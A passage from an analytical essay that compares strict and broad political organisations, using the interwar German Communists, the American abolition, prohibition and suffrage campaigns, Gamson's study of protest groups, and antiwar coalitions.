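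In the parliamentary election of November 1932, the Nazis won 33.1 per cent of the vote, the Social Democrats 20.4 per cent and the Communists 16.9 per cent. The two workers' parties together had 37.3 per cent, more than the Nazis. President Paul von Hindenburg appointed Hitler chancellor on 30 January 1933, and within weeks the police were arresting thousands of Communists. On 1 April the Comintern's leaders declared that the German party's policy had been entirely correct.

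Strictness did not keep the party small in these years. Its vote rose from 10.6 per cent in 1928 to 16.9 per cent in November 1932, as the Depression put millions of Germans out of work. A more flexible party might have grown even faster, or it might have lost angry voters to other parties. The stronger criticism is that the party directed much of its supporters' effort against the largest organisation that might have helped them.

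But the Social Democrats did not much want an alliance either. On 1 May 1929 the Berlin police, under a Social Democratic chief, fired on people during banned Communist demonstrations and killed about thirty. From 1930 the Social Democrats tolerated a conservative government that was cutting wages and benefits, because they feared something worse, and in 1932 they supported Hindenburg for president. Some of their leaders regarded Communists and Nazis as much the same. The Communists called for a general strike in July 1932, after the national government had deposed the Social Democratic ministers in Prussia, and again on the day Hitler took office. The Social Democrats and the unions refused both times. A strike would have been risky during mass unemployment, and the Social Democrats found it hard to trust an offer from people who had spent years calling them fascists.

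The Social Democratic Party was much less strict than the Communist one, so doctrine cannot be the only reason they failed to cooperate. They competed for the same workers, and they had been bitter enemies since 1919, when a government led by Social Democrats used troops and volunteer units against a Communist rising. The official line made the quarrel harder to settle, because a local Communist leader who wanted a truce was now contradicting the Comintern as well as his own colleagues.

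The Social Democrats and Communists could not have formed a government by combining their votes either. Together they had 221 of the 584 seats, short of the 293 needed for a majority. Adding the two Catholic parties would have given them 311, but the Catholics would have had to govern with a party that wanted to abolish parliamentary democracy, and some Social Democratic voters might have deserted. The Communists and Nazis together had 296 seats, enough to defeat any government, but they could not form one. In any case, chancellors since 1930 had governed mainly through the president's emergency powers, and Hindenburg appointed Hitler without a parliamentary majority.

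An alliance might have mattered more outside parliament, through strikes or joint defence against Nazi violence. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped Hitler, but the narrower criticism that the doctrine kept the party from finding out is easier to defend. Communists and Social Democrats acted together in some towns and workplaces, but the leadership had no reason to treat these attempts as useful evidence because the doctrine had already settled the question.

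### The reversal of 1934–35

The change began in France. On 6 February 1934 right-wing groups rioted in Paris, and many French workers feared a repeat of what had happened in Germany. The French Communist Party signed a pact with the Socialists on 27 July. In the summer of 1935 the Comintern's Seventh Congress extended the policy to all Communist parties, calling for a Popular Front of Communists, Socialists and middle-class parties against fascism. The French Popular Front won the 1936 election and formed a government under the Socialist Léon Blum, which the Communists supported without taking ministries.

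The discipline that had kept the German party on its course also allowed the Communists to reverse quickly. In the spring of 1934 the French party was still denouncing the Socialists, and by summer the two were allies. The occupiers of Gezi Park could not have made such a turn, since nobody had the authority to decide it.

But the reversal came about six years after the old policy began, and by then the Nazis had destroyed the German party. It also suited the Soviet government, which by 1934 feared Germany and wanted France as an ally. The members' experience may have contributed to the reversal, especially in France, but the members could not change the line on their own.

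It is hard to tell why the Communists obeyed. If many had privately disliked the old policy, Kuran's theory would help explain why they welcomed its end so readily. But a disciplined party might have followed almost any instruction from Moscow, and most members did accept another abrupt change in 1939, when the Soviet Union signed a pact with Hitler. The German case is also poor evidence about groups whose members choose their own doctrine, because the policy came from Moscow and the members' obedience reflects authority at least as much as belief.

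### How a disagreement becomes a question of membership

In a group without a creed, members who lose a vote can keep saying that the majority is wrong and try again next year. If the majority writes its view into the official ideology, the members who lost have to keep quiet, pretend to have changed their minds, or break the rules of membership. Leaders are also less free to tolerate dissenters, since doing so would suggest that the required belief is optional.

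In 1903 Akimov described a Russian party member who disagreed only about land, and who would have faced this choice. A longer creed gives members more points on which disagreement can lead to the same choice. Groups with a single demand, such as the PauseAI organisations, which call for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, give their members fewer official positions to contradict.

Heinrich Brandler and August Thalheimer, who had led the German Communist Party in the early 1920s, opposed the new line and wanted joint action with Social Democratic organisations. The party expelled them and their supporters in the winter of 1928–29, and they founded a rival organisation, the Communist Party Opposition.

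In France, Jacques Doriot, the Communist mayor of Saint-Denis, demanded an alliance with the Socialists in early 1934. The party expelled him in June, a month before it signed the alliance he had asked for. The formal charge was indiscipline, which included refusing to go to Moscow to discuss the dispute. Once the party had adopted his policy, readmitting him would have meant conceding that a member could be right to defy it. Doriot later founded a fascist party, so the Communists may have been better off without him for other reasons.

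### Whether strict groups split more often

These cases fit Zald and Ash's expectation that exclusive organisations split more often than inclusive ones. But Zald and Ash offered it as a proposition to test, and a few famous expulsions do not show how often either kind splits. Communist parties combined a long doctrine with central control and heavy demands on members' time, and any of these might have caused the quarrels.

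But the stricter religious communes lasted longer, which suggests that strictness doesn't usually tear groups apart. One explanation is that demanding groups deter potential dissenters from joining. Members who have given up friends and careers for a group also have more to lose by leaving it. These effects may outweigh a creed's tendency to turn arguments into expulsions, at least where the creed leaves practical questions open.

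Broader groups split too, and not always over beliefs. The German Social Democrats stayed together through a dispute over doctrine but later split over a demand that their deputies vote together. Before the First World War, the party had an official Marxist programme but tolerated Eduard Bernstein, who openly argued that much of Marxism was mistaken. In 1916, during the war, its parliamentary group expelled 18 deputies for voting against an emergency budget. Opponents of the war founded a separate party the following year. Bernstein joined it, and so did Karl Kautsky, one of his chief opponents in the dispute over Marxism.

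A broad group can break up even when its members would be better off overall by staying together. Spolaore gives the example of three regions of equal size, North, Center and South. Suppose, using numbers added here for illustration, that each region would pay $30 a head for its own government but only $10 in a union. The union follows the Center's preferred policy because the Center has the middle position, and each person in the North and South loses the equivalent of $25 as a result. The union therefore costs them $35 each, $5 more than governing themselves, even though the average across all three regions would fall from $30 to about $27.

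| | Saving from the union | Loss from a disliked policy | Net gain from the union |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | $20 | $25 | −$5 |
| Center | $20 | $0 | $20 |
| South | $20 | $25 | −$5 |

The North and South both want to leave, so two-thirds of the people vote to end a union that benefits the three regions as a whole. They don't consider the extra $20 that each person in the Center will have to pay. Alesina and Spolaore reached a similar result in their model, where voting on borders produces √(*ga*/2*k*) countries instead of the efficient √(*ga*/4*k*). In the earlier example of 1,000 supporters, voting would produce about 2.8 groups, or three after rounding, instead of two.

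The Center could prevent this by compensating the other two regions. If each person in the Center paid $16.67 and each person in the North and South received half that, everyone would gain $3.33 from the union. But Spolaore noted that the North and South might not believe the payments would continue once they had joined. Moderates in a broad coalition have the same problem when they promise radicals a share of the budget or a turn at choosing the campaign.

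It is also hard to compare how often groups split. Historians count a split when forty people expelled from a strict party publish a manifesto, but often nobody records it when a church stops sending anyone to a coalition's meetings. A fair comparison would also have to allow for size, because large groups have more factions that could survive on their own, and for the differences that led people to form strict or broad groups. Spolaore compared small countries to houses built before modern heating. People in cold climates built small houses because they were easier to heat, but those houses could still be colder than large ones in warm climates. Similarly, people in a quarrelsome movement may form small, strict groups to limit the quarrelling, and these groups may still split more often than broad groups in a calmer movement.

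The causal argument is therefore stronger than the statistical evidence. A group that requires shared beliefs has more grounds for formally expelling members, particularly if those beliefs cover tactics. There is much less reason to think that strict groups lose more people overall, because members of broad groups can leave without any formal break.

Expelling a few people can still do disproportionate damage. When the German Communist Party expelled the members who formed the Communist Party Opposition, it lost some of the people best placed to tell it that it was wrong. The Opposition argued for joint action against the Nazis while there was still time to try it. But it had only a few thousand members, too few to act on their own, and their former comrades had been told to treat the group as an enemy.

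## Abolition, prohibition and women's suffrage

The American campaigns against slavery and alcohol and for women's right to vote each had a stricter organisation and a broader one pursuing the same end. Comparing the two within each campaign keeps the cause and the country constant, although the organisations had different leaders and were sometimes strongest in different decades.

### The American Anti-Slavery Society

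Sixty delegates founded the American Anti-Slavery Society in Philadelphia in December 1833. According to EBSCO's *American Anti-Slavery Society*, they approved a declaration calling for immediate and total abolition without compensation to slave owners. William Lloyd Garrison, a Boston newspaper editor, was one of the three people who wrote it. Anyone could join who accepted the society's principles, gave it money and did not own slaves. Accepting immediate abolition was a strict requirement, because most white Americans thought it dangerous. But members could disagree about churches, political parties and the position of women.

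The society grew from 200 local branches in 1835 to 2,000 by 1840, with nearly 200,000 members, according to Macmillan's *Evangelical Abolitionism*. Between 1835 and 1838 it sent Congress petitions with nearly 500,000 signatures. The petitions asked Congress to end slavery in the District of Columbia, end the slave trade between states, and ban new slave states. Petitions suited a large membership because a branch could collect signatures without its members having to agree on anything else.

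Elections were harder to agree on. Garrison had come to believe that governments rested on violence and that he could not in good conscience vote. Henry Stanton, one of the society's officers, thought abolitionists had a duty to use their votes against slavery. At a Massachusetts meeting in 1839 he asked Garrison whether voting was a sin, and Garrison answered that it was for him. According to the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian advocacy group, Stanton read the society's pledge "to influence Congress" as a mandate for electoral work, including a third party. Garrison replied that there were many ways to influence Congress without running candidates.

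The society split at its annual meeting in New York in May 1840. The meeting voted, by roughly 560 to 450, to put Abby Kelley, a Quaker lecturer, on its business committee. Opponents of the appointment, led by the merchant Lewis Tappan, walked out and founded a rival society. Garrison had also proposed that abolitionists each follow their own conscience on electoral politics, but this compromise failed. After the walkout, no single organisation could speak for abolitionism, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Divisions within the Anti-Slavery Movement*.

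In *Means and ends in American abolitionism*, Kraditor (1969) argues that Garrison defended a platform open to everyone who opposed slavery, whatever else they believed. He accepted that such a society could have no common position on voting, though his opponents wanted one. On this account, Garrison held the most radical opinions but defended the looser condition of membership. Historians had often blamed him for wrecking a broad movement by tying it to women's rights and his unusual religious views.

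Her reading fits the dispute over voting better than the dispute over women. The society could leave voting to each member's conscience, just as an incompletely theorised agreement leaves people their own reasons. But it had to either seat Kelley on the committee or exclude her, and neither choice could seem neutral to both Kelley and a minister who thought the Bible forbade her appointment. Even a broad group has to decide who may hold office, and the decision can drive away members who agree about the group's purpose.

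Garrison's society lost much of its income after the split. In 1844 its annual meeting adopted the slogan "No Union with Slaveholders" and called on abolitionists to withdraw from a political system that protected slavery. Members who disagreed could stay, but the society now had an official position on the question that Garrison had wanted to leave open in 1840.

### From the Liberty Party to the Republicans

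Abolitionists who wanted to run candidates had already formed the Liberty Party before the walkout. The party wanted the federal government to stop supporting slavery wherever it had the power. Its successors won more votes with more limited demands.

| Election | Party and candidate | Main demand | Share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1840 | Liberty, James Birney | End federal support for slavery | 0.3% |
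| 1844 | Liberty, James Birney | End federal support for slavery | 2.3% |
| 1848 | Free Soil, Martin Van Buren | No slavery in the western territories | 10.1% |
| 1852 | Free Soil, John Hale | No slavery in the western territories | 4.9% |
| 1856 | Republican, John Frémont | No slavery in the western territories | 33.1% |
| 1860 | Republican, Abraham Lincoln | No slavery in the western territories | 39.8% |

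The Free Soil Party united most of the Liberty Party with antislavery Whigs and a faction of New York Democrats. Some of its supporters hated slavery, while others mainly wanted to reserve western land for free white workers. Its candidate, Van Buren, had opposed abolition in the District of Columbia as president. Most of the New York Democrats soon returned to their old party, which helps explain why the Free Soil vote fell by half in 1852.

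The weaker demand was only one reason for the growth. The United States took a vast territory from Mexico in 1848, and in 1854 Congress opened Kansas and Nebraska to slavery. Both events made slavery in the western territories an urgent issue for northerners who had never attended an abolitionist meeting. The Liberty Party might have grown in the 1850s too, though probably not to 40 per cent.

A small party can also hurt its own cause. In 1844 Birney took about 15,800 votes in New York, which the Democrat James Polk carried by about 5,100. If a third of Birney's voters had chosen the Whig, Henry Clay, Clay would have won the state and the presidency. Clay owned slaves, so many Liberty voters saw little difference between the two men. But Polk was much keener to add Texas, a slave state, and he took the country into the war with Mexico.

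The Republicans, the broad party, won in 1860 on a promise not to interfere with slavery in the states where it existed. Eleven of those states then seceded, and abolition came in 1865 after a civil war. Unlike Garrison's society and the Liberty Party, the Republican coalition was large enough to win an election, but it adopted their aim only during the war. Nobody can tell how long slavery would have lasted if the South had accepted Lincoln's victory. The abolitionists had spent thirty years persuading northerners that slavery was wrong, which probably made the Republican Party possible, but votes in presidential elections are a poor measure of that influence.

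### The Prohibition Party

Activists founded the Prohibition Party in Chicago in 1869, with delegates from 20 states. They wanted to outlaw the manufacture and sale of alcohol, and thought neither major party would ever do it. The encyclopedia entry *Prohibition Party* describes the party's first platform as surprisingly broad. The platform included strong government support for public education, and the party was among the first to make women's suffrage an important demand.

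The Prohibition Party's 1892 platform called prohibition the dominant issue in national politics and offered full fellowship to everyone who agreed with it on that issue. But supporters had to leave the party they usually voted for. A Republican who wanted to close the saloons and also keep the tariff had to give up his influence over the tariff. Very few did. The party's vote peaked that year at 265,000, according to Annenberg Classroom's *National Prohibition Party Forms*, or about 2.2 per cent of the total.

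According to *The Split In The Prohibition Party*, a newspaper article of the period, the party had influenced national politics only in 1884. That year the Democrats won New York by so few votes that the Prohibition candidate may have decided the result there. If so, the party helped to elect Grover Cleveland, who was not a prohibitionist.

At its 1896 convention in Pittsburgh, the Prohibition Party fought over how many issues to include in its platform. "Narrow-gaugers" wanted a platform about alcohol alone. "Broad-gaugers" also wanted women's suffrage, other reforms and the free coinage of silver, which many indebted farmers expected to raise prices and ease their debts. The names are misleading because a platform that requires people to accept more positions usually suits fewer of them. The Pittsburgh Post reported an uproar, with a delegate shouting from a chair and repeated points of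 order.

The narrow-gaugers, who wanted to drop the other issues, won. Some of the losers left to form their own party, whose presidential candidate received about 14,000 votes. The Prohibition Party's vote fell to about 131,000, half its total four years earlier. The decline doesn't prove that dropping the other issues was a mistake, because the Democrats had nominated William Jennings Bryan, a champion of silver whom many reformers wanted to vote for. But with a narrow platform, supporters still had to desert their usual party, which was the main obstacle to joining.

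The party also had trouble making decisions. In March 1918 its convention in Chicago debated for two days whether to merge with the National Party, which pro-war socialists had helped to found. According to *Prohibition Row Causes Split*, a newspaper report, most delegates favoured the merger but fell short of the two-thirds required by a rule meant to protect the minority. After the merger failed, fifty-one of its supporters left for the National Party that night, and about a hundred more, including the national chairman, said they would follow.

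### The Anti-Saloon League

The Anti-Saloon League began in Ohio in 1893 and became national two years later. It worked mainly through Protestant churches, which let its speakers into their pulpits and collected money for it. Its supporters did not have to change parties or adopt a wider programme. A small group of salaried officials decided which candidates to endorse. Ordinary supporters had little control, but they had few duties beyond giving money and voting.

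The League's test for politicians was equally narrow. It supported any candidate who would vote for prohibition, regardless of his party or how much he drank. The National Endowment for the Humanities' *Going Dry* says it campaigned "mercilessly" against those who opposed it. Members of the Prohibition Party thought this unprincipled. In 1905 the League turned against Myron Herrick, the Republican governor of Ohio, who had weakened a bill letting neighbourhoods ban saloons. It backed a dry Democrat, who won, although Republicans took the other statewide offices.

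Suppose a tenth of voters care about prohibition more than anything else. If they form a party, it finishes third. If they all vote for whichever major candidate supports prohibition, he needs only 40 of the other 90 percentage points to reach half the vote. They can decide any contest in which the other voters divide more evenly than about 56 to 44. This assumes that one candidate is willing to support prohibition and that his promise does not drive away as many voters as it attracts. Opponents of prohibition could have used the same method, but they were less organised.

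The League also accepted partial victories. In Illinois it obtained a law in 1907 that let voters ban saloons locally, and by 1910 it had helped to make 40 of the state's 102 counties dry, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*. The League drew support from across the parties, but it had much less success in large cities and among Catholics, Jews, Episcopalians and German Lutherans.

Congress passed the Eighteenth Amendment, banning the manufacture, sale and transport of intoxicating liquor, in December 1917. Nebraska became the 36th state to ratify it on 16 January 1919, and national prohibition began a year later. The League deserves much of the credit, but the federal income tax, introduced in 1913, had also helped by making the government less dependent on liquor taxes. The war with Germany then turned people against the brewers, many of whom were German American, and the League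 quickly took advantage of this.

The comparison with the Prohibition Party still favours the League, because both organisations faced similar voters for more than twenty years. The party started earlier and asked for the same thing. Its members refused on principle to work with politicians from other parties, which left the party outside the process while the League obtained the law.

### After the amendment

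The League had agreed on how to judge a candidate but not on what to do after winning. Wayne Wheeler, its chief lobbyist, wanted strict enforcement and continued pressure on officials. Ernest Cherrington, who ran its publishing, preferred to teach people about alcohol so that they would give it up voluntarily. According to Westerville Public Library's *Post-Ratification*, the two men were already in conflict when the League's superintendent, Purley Baker, fell ill in 1924. Cherrington wanted the post and had many supporters, but Wheeler's candidate, Francis Scott McBride, got it.

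Neither policy followed from the test that had won the League its victories. A churchgoer could have voted dry for twenty years without considering whether police should raid private clubs. Cherrington argued in *Education Will Keep Prohibition in the Constitution* that only "the slow yet sure processes of education" could build a lasting majority. If he was right, the League had won the amendment through pressure before enough people believed in prohibition to form that majority.

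The word "intoxicating" caused similar trouble. Some supporters of the amendment expected it to ban whisky but not beer or wine. The Volstead Act, which enforced the amendment, banned all three by setting the limit at half a per cent of alcohol. The amendment's supporters had formed what Critch would call a conflationary alliance.

Wheeler died in September 1927. That December the League voted to replace his private pressure on officials with open publicity, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Bacchus Deployed* (1927). But Time's *To Make a Better Country* described a compromise between pressure and publicity. McBride remained superintendent and warned politicians that only drys would receive the League's money, while Cherrington became director of publicity, education and research.

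The states repealed prohibition in December 1933. The Depression had made liquor taxes and brewery jobs attractive again, and many people had grown tired of bootleggers and gangsters, so a more united League might have lost too. Still, the League's narrow test was much less useful for defending prohibition than for winning it, because identifying congressmen who would vote dry did not persuade their constituents to obey the law.

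### Two suffrage organisations

The National American Woman Suffrage Association was the broad organisation in the last years of the campaign for women's votes. Supporters joined through local or state associations, usually for small dues, and did not have to agree on parties, war or race. By 1917 the association claimed about two million members. The state associations chose their own campaigns and for years spent much of their effort on state referendums, most of which they lost.

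Alice Paul and Lucy Burns, who had learned militant methods in Britain, took over the association's small Washington committee at the end of 1912. They wanted to put all their effort into an amendment to the federal Constitution, and founded the Congressional Union in 1913 to work for it. They broke with the association the following year, and in 1917 the Union became part of the National Woman's Party. The Union was open to women who regarded suffrage as the foremost political issue and would work for it regardless of any party's interests. A loyal Democrat could not accept that condition, though the entrance fee was only 25 cents. The most active members later went to prison. The party had perhaps 50,000 members at its height, and Paul and a small committee decided its policy.

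The two organisations disagreed about whom to punish. Paul followed the British suffragettes in holding the party in power responsible. She blamed the Democrats for the amendment's failure and campaigned against all of them in the western states where women could already vote. The association thought it foolish to oppose Democrats who had always supported suffrage. The policy had little visible effect in 1916, when President Woodrow Wilson carried ten of the twelve states where women could vote for president.

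In January 1917 the Woman's Party began picketing the White House, and it continued after the United States entered the First World War in April. The police made about 500 arrests over the next two years, and 168 women served time in jail. Some went on hunger strike, and prison staff force-fed them. A broad organisation could hardly have kept up the pickets, since many of its members would have thought it disloyal to embarrass a president in wartime.

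But the National American Woman Suffrage Association also learned to carry out a common plan. Carrie Chapman Catt became its president in 1915, and in 1916 she presented a strategy that state leaders pledged to follow. Associations in states where women voted would press Congress for the amendment. A few others, in states where a referendum might succeed, would seek one. Southern associations would ask for more limited voting rights. Catt asked the associations to agree only on the amendment. Her plan is good evidence that groups can act together without a shared creed, though she had to take considerable authority away from the state associations.

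The plan's most important success came in November 1917, when New York's voters approved women's suffrage. A year later the association campaigned against four senators who opposed the amendment, and two of them lost. This was much closer to the Anti-Saloon League's method than to the association's earlier polite persuasion.

### What breadth cost

Many southern members of the National American Woman Suffrage Association wanted votes only for white women. In 1895 Susan B. Anthony asked Frederick Douglass, the Black abolitionist and a lifelong supporter of women's suffrage, to stay away from the association's convention in Atlanta. At the 1903 convention in New Orleans, the association's leaders declared that each state association could set its own terms, which let southern branches exclude Black women. In 1919 the association asked a federation of Black women's clubs in the Northeast to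 postpone its application for membership because it feared losing southern votes for the suffrage amendment.

The association also weakened its demand. In 1914 its Washington committee backed a different amendment, which would only have made it easier to hold state referendums on suffrage. The amendment was meant to satisfy people who objected to federal control of voting, but it confused Congress about what suffragists wanted, and the association dropped it in less than two years.

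These concessions won little support in the Deep South. Kate Gordon of Louisiana, a former officer of the association, opposed the federal amendment and campaigned against ratification. Of the eleven former Confederate states, only Texas, Arkansas and Tennessee ratified by August 1920. But Tennessee's vote was the last one needed, so a defender of the concessions could say that even a small gain in the South was decisive. The concessions harmed Black women, and Southern states kept most of them from voting for another 45 years.

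The stricter organisation treated Black women little better. When Paul organised a suffrage parade in Washington in 1913, Black women were supposed to march separately, to avoid offending white southerners. Ida B. Wells, the Black journalist, refused and joined the white women from Illinois mid-march. After 1920 Paul declined to have the Woman's Party take up the disfranchisement of southern Black women, calling it a matter of race. The party's commitment to a single issue excluded the subject as effectively as the broad organisation's wish to keep its southern members.

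### Which organisation mattered more

The participants disagreed about who deserved credit for winning the vote. Doris Stevens, who had been jailed, credited the militants in *Jailed for Freedom* (1920). Catt and Nettie Rogers Shuler emphasised the long work of the National American Woman Suffrage Association in *Woman Suffrage and Politics* (1923). Historians have continued the argument. In 1986 Christine Lunardini argued that the Woman's Party had been important, while in 1996 Sara Hunter Graham portrayed the association under Catt as an effective modern pressure group.

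The timing doesn't show whether Paul's militant protest or Catt's broader campaign did more to win the suffrage amendment. Wilson announced his support on 9 January 1918, and the House passed the amendment the next day by 274 votes to 136, the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority. New York had given women the vote two months earlier, so the largest delegation in Congress now had women among its voters. That same November, the authorities had released Paul and other hunger strikers after reports of brutality in prison embarrassed the government. Wilson also wanted women's help with the war, which Catt had offered.

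The association has the stronger case on votes in Congress. Women could already vote in many states by 1919, and a senator from one of them risked losing his seat if he opposed the amendment, which was a threat pickets could not make. But Paul had made the federal amendment her focus three years before Catt did so in her plan, so the Woman's Party has the stronger case on the choice of goal. Paul's militancy may also have made Wilson more willing to deal with Catt, which would be an example of the radical flank effect, but it also angered some congressmen.

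The suffrage campaign suggests that the broad organisation was weak before 1916 more because it was divided into independent state campaigns than because of its members' opinions. Those opinions were still mixed in 1917, when the plan was working. The campaign does not support a simple choice between strict and broad organisations.

### William Gamson's 53 groups

These three movements are a poor sample for judging the effects of strictness. All of them eventually obtained a constitutional amendment, which is partly why people remember their organisations. Kolb notes in *Protest and Opportunities* that scholars tend to study strong or successful movements and rarely examine failed ones in depth. If strictness had ruined many groups that are now forgotten, comparing famous ones would not reveal it.

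William Gamson tried to avoid this in *The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975). He drew a random sample from hundreds of American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, and studied the 53 that resulted. He counted two kinds of success. A group won acceptance if its opponents came to treat it as a valid representative of legitimate interests, and it won new advantages if the people it spoke for gained benefits during or after its campaign. Combining the two gives four outcomes:

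| | New advantages | No new advantages |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptance** | Full response | Co-optation |
| **No acceptance** | Preemption | Collapse |

The textbook chapter *The Outcomes of Social Movements* reports that 58 per cent of the groups, or 31, won acceptance, new advantages or both. Fuller gives the share that won new advantages as 49 per cent, or 26 groups. So five groups were accepted without winning new advantages, and 22 won neither. Overall, the groups did far worse than the famous movements suggest, though most won something.

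Gamson then compared the features of successful and unsuccessful groups. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort*, summarises the results. Single-issue groups did better than groups with several issues. Centralised groups, which had one dominant leader or a central committee, did better than decentralised ones. Bureaucratic groups, which had a written constitution, a list of members and several internal levels, were also more successful, as were groups that offered benefits only to contributors, as Olson recommended. Factional groups were less successful, and about 23 groups, or 43 per cent of the sample, formally split.

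Gamson's categories do not measure whether members had to share an official belief, so these findings support strict groups less than they seem to. Centralisation concerns authority, and a single-issue group may ask its members to believe very little. The Anti-Saloon League was centralised, had one issue and admitted people from both parties, so it would support both Gamson's findings and the case for a broad membership.

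Splits could also be either a cause or a result of failure. A split divides a group's money and supporters, but a group that keeps losing is more likely to quarrel about why. The 1840 split followed years of Congress refusing to even discuss antislavery petitions, and impatience with petitioning was one reason some abolitionists wanted to form a political party.

The sample is also small. If about 23 groups split and 30 did not, and roughly half of all groups succeeded, the two success rates would have to differ by about 27 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold, so smaller effects could easily be missed. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) describes further objections from other scholars, who noted that trade unions made up a large part of the sample, that one group's success might depend on another's, and that Gamson mostly examined one feature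 at a time. If bureaucratic groups also tended to have modest goals, such a comparison could not show whether the bureaucracy or the modest goals had helped them.

### The reanalyses

Gamson printed his complete data, so others could reanalyse it with better methods. *The success of protest groups* (Steedly and Foley, 1979) considered several features together. The most important was whether a group wanted to replace or destroy its opponents. Groups that did usually failed. The number of alliances came second, followed by the absence of factions and then by specific, limited goals. Alliances matter here because they let a group gain support without loosening its membership rules. But allies may also prefer to join a group that already seems likely to win.

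John Mirowsky and Catherine Ross found in 1981 that a group's own beliefs, goals and organisation mattered more to its success than outside support or the general situation. They confirmed that splits were associated with failure, and found that centralisation and bureaucracy helped a group win acceptance but not new advantages. *The Outcomes of Social Movements* attributes the gain in acceptance to officials finding it easier to talk to a group with identifiable leaders. The association's access to Wilson and the government's difficulty in finding anyone to negotiate with at Gezi Park both fit this explanation.

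Jack Goldstone rejected most of Gamson's conclusions in 1980. He criticised how Gamson had classified groups and outcomes, and found that organisation and tactics had no effect on success. After comparing the timing of victories with a model based on chance, he concluded that it depended on broad national crises rather than on how a group was organised. Gamson disputed this, and the argument continued in print.

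Suppose, as an illustration, that every group has a 5 per cent chance of winning in any year, however it is organised. About 40 per cent of groups that last ten years would win, and about 64 per cent of those that last twenty. If centralised groups last longer, they will win more often in a table like Gamson's, even though centralisation does not improve their chances in any given year. Centralisation would still be worth having, because a group that has dissolved cannot benefit from the next crisis. However, the Prohibition Party lasted longer than almost any other small party, but it was the League that made use of the war.

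R. Scott Frey, Thomas Dietz and Linda Kalof reanalysed the data in 1992. To see how much the results depended on disputed classifications, they used three versions: Gamson's original, one with Goldstone's changes and one with their own. They looked only at new advantages. Giugni reports that two features stood out: not aiming to displace the opponent and not having factions. Frey, Dietz and Kalof also accepted part of Goldstone's argument and called for a model that included both a group's strategy and the constraints around it.

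The finding about factions has held up better than the one about centralisation. It gives strict groups a reason to value unity, but does not show that requiring a creed produces it. A group can also avoid splits by leaving divisive questions open, as Garrison proposed to do about voting, or by asking so little of members that they have nothing to fight over. Gamson's data do not show whether a group was united because its members all believed the same thing or because it did not require them to.

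Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward doubted that poor people should build large organisations. In *Poor People's Movements* (1977), they argued that the poor win concessions by disrupting institutions, through strikes, sit-ins and refusals to pay rent. In their view, recruiting members takes time away from disruption, and leaders who need money turn to elites, who give it only if the organisation helps to calm the unrest. Their cases were twentieth-century movements of people with few other sources of power. The Anti-Saloon League, whose supporters had votes, churches and money, had much less reason to avoid building an organisation.

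## Combining a strict core with a broad coalition

Lenin wanted a small, disciplined party with much looser organisations around it. The American movement against the Vietnam War came close to this, although most marchers never joined the party involved. Later movements tried other ways to combine commitment with numbers, sometimes without any agreement between the strict group and the broad one.

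### A disciplined party in the movement against the Vietnam War

The Socialist Workers Party followed Leon Trotsky's version of revolutionary Marxism. It never had more than a few thousand members, including those in its youth group. Members had to accept the party's programme and publicly support its decisions, including decisions they had argued against in private.

The party urged antiwar coalitions to adopt one demand, the immediate withdrawal of US troops, which became the slogan "Out Now". It wanted them to admit anyone who accepted that demand, and to hold legal, peaceful marches that people could join without risking arrest. The party hoped the Vietnamese revolution would win, pacifists opposed all wars, and many liberals thought this one was not worth the lives lost. They could all march for withdrawal, so the slogan was an incompletely theorised agreement. But it excluded people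 who wanted to negotiate before withdrawing, as many established peace groups did in the mid-1960s.

In June 1970, activists at a conference in Cleveland founded the National Peace Action Coalition, which campaigned only against the Vietnam War. Many pacifists and radicals preferred a rival, the People's Coalition for Peace and Justice, which also campaigned against racism, poverty and repression and supported civil disobedience. They argued that war and these other evils had common causes, so ending one war would not prevent the next. The single-issue organisers thought each added demand would drive away people who opposed the war.

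Both coalitions supported a march in Washington on 24 April 1971, which drew several hundred thousand people. In early May the People's Coalition backed an attempt to block the capital's streets, and the police arrested about 12,000 people. The blockade needed people willing to go to jail, and far fewer were willing to do that than to march.

A small party could have great influence in such coalitions because the coalitions' conferences were often open to anyone. Suppose 1,000 people attend and 40 of them always vote together. If each of the others is equally likely to vote either way, the 40 will win about 90 per cent of the time. If only 200 people stay to the end, including all 40, the 40 will almost never lose. Real participants influence one another and don't vote at random, so these figures exaggerate the party's power on questions where most people have firm opinions. But many people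 have no firm opinion on details such as dates, speakers and officers.

Critics accused the party of using this advantage to capture the movement. The International Communist League, a rival Trotskyist organisation, says the Socialist Workers Party "led and dominated" the National Peace Action Coalition. But the League's main complaint is that the party allied with supporters of capitalism against people who openly backed the revolution in Vietnam. The League is a hostile source, but the party may well have controlled the coalition while keeping its own doctrine out of the coalition's demand.

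That restraint made the arrangement tolerable to liberals, but it could not make them trust the party. A partner who suspects that 40 people settled the vote the night before has little reason to attend the next meeting. The coalition could reduce this problem by giving each organisation one vote, but then a party might create several small organisations. The single demand also limited how long the coalition could last. After the last American combat troops left Vietnam in March 1973, people who had agreed only on withdrawal had no common reason to continue.

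### Two coalitions on one stage

The more radical activists in the movement against the Iraq War had their own coalition, International ANSWER (Act Now to Stop War and End Racism). Global Policy Forum's *Future of the Global Peace Movement* (2005) described it as closely aligned with a radical party, the Workers World Party. ANSWER's rival, United for Peace and Justice, considered itself a "true coalition" of people with many political views. Activists founded it in October 2002, and more than 1,400 local and national groups eventually belonged to it, according to ZNetwork's *United for peace & justice Ufpj*.

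The two coalitions sometimes marched together, agreeing on a date, a route and a stage but not on a common message. For the march in Washington on 24 September 2005, they divided the stage time equally and had different speakers and banners, according to CounterVortex's *The Politics of the Anti-War Movement*. ANSWER put the attendance at more than 300,000. Groups at a 2026 march in London about AI would also keep separate branding.

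Separate banners let each coalition control its own words, but not what the public thought of the march as a whole. A military family might march with United for Peace and Justice and then see a speaker from ANSWER representing the march on the evening news. In March 2005 the New York branch of United for Peace and Justice had already declined to join a different protest, partly because of this problem. *UFPJ Responds* (2005) explained that early material for that protest had supported the Iraqi resistance, which some of the coalition's member groups strongly opposed. The branch also cited an "extremely negative" experience working with ANSWER and an overlapping group.

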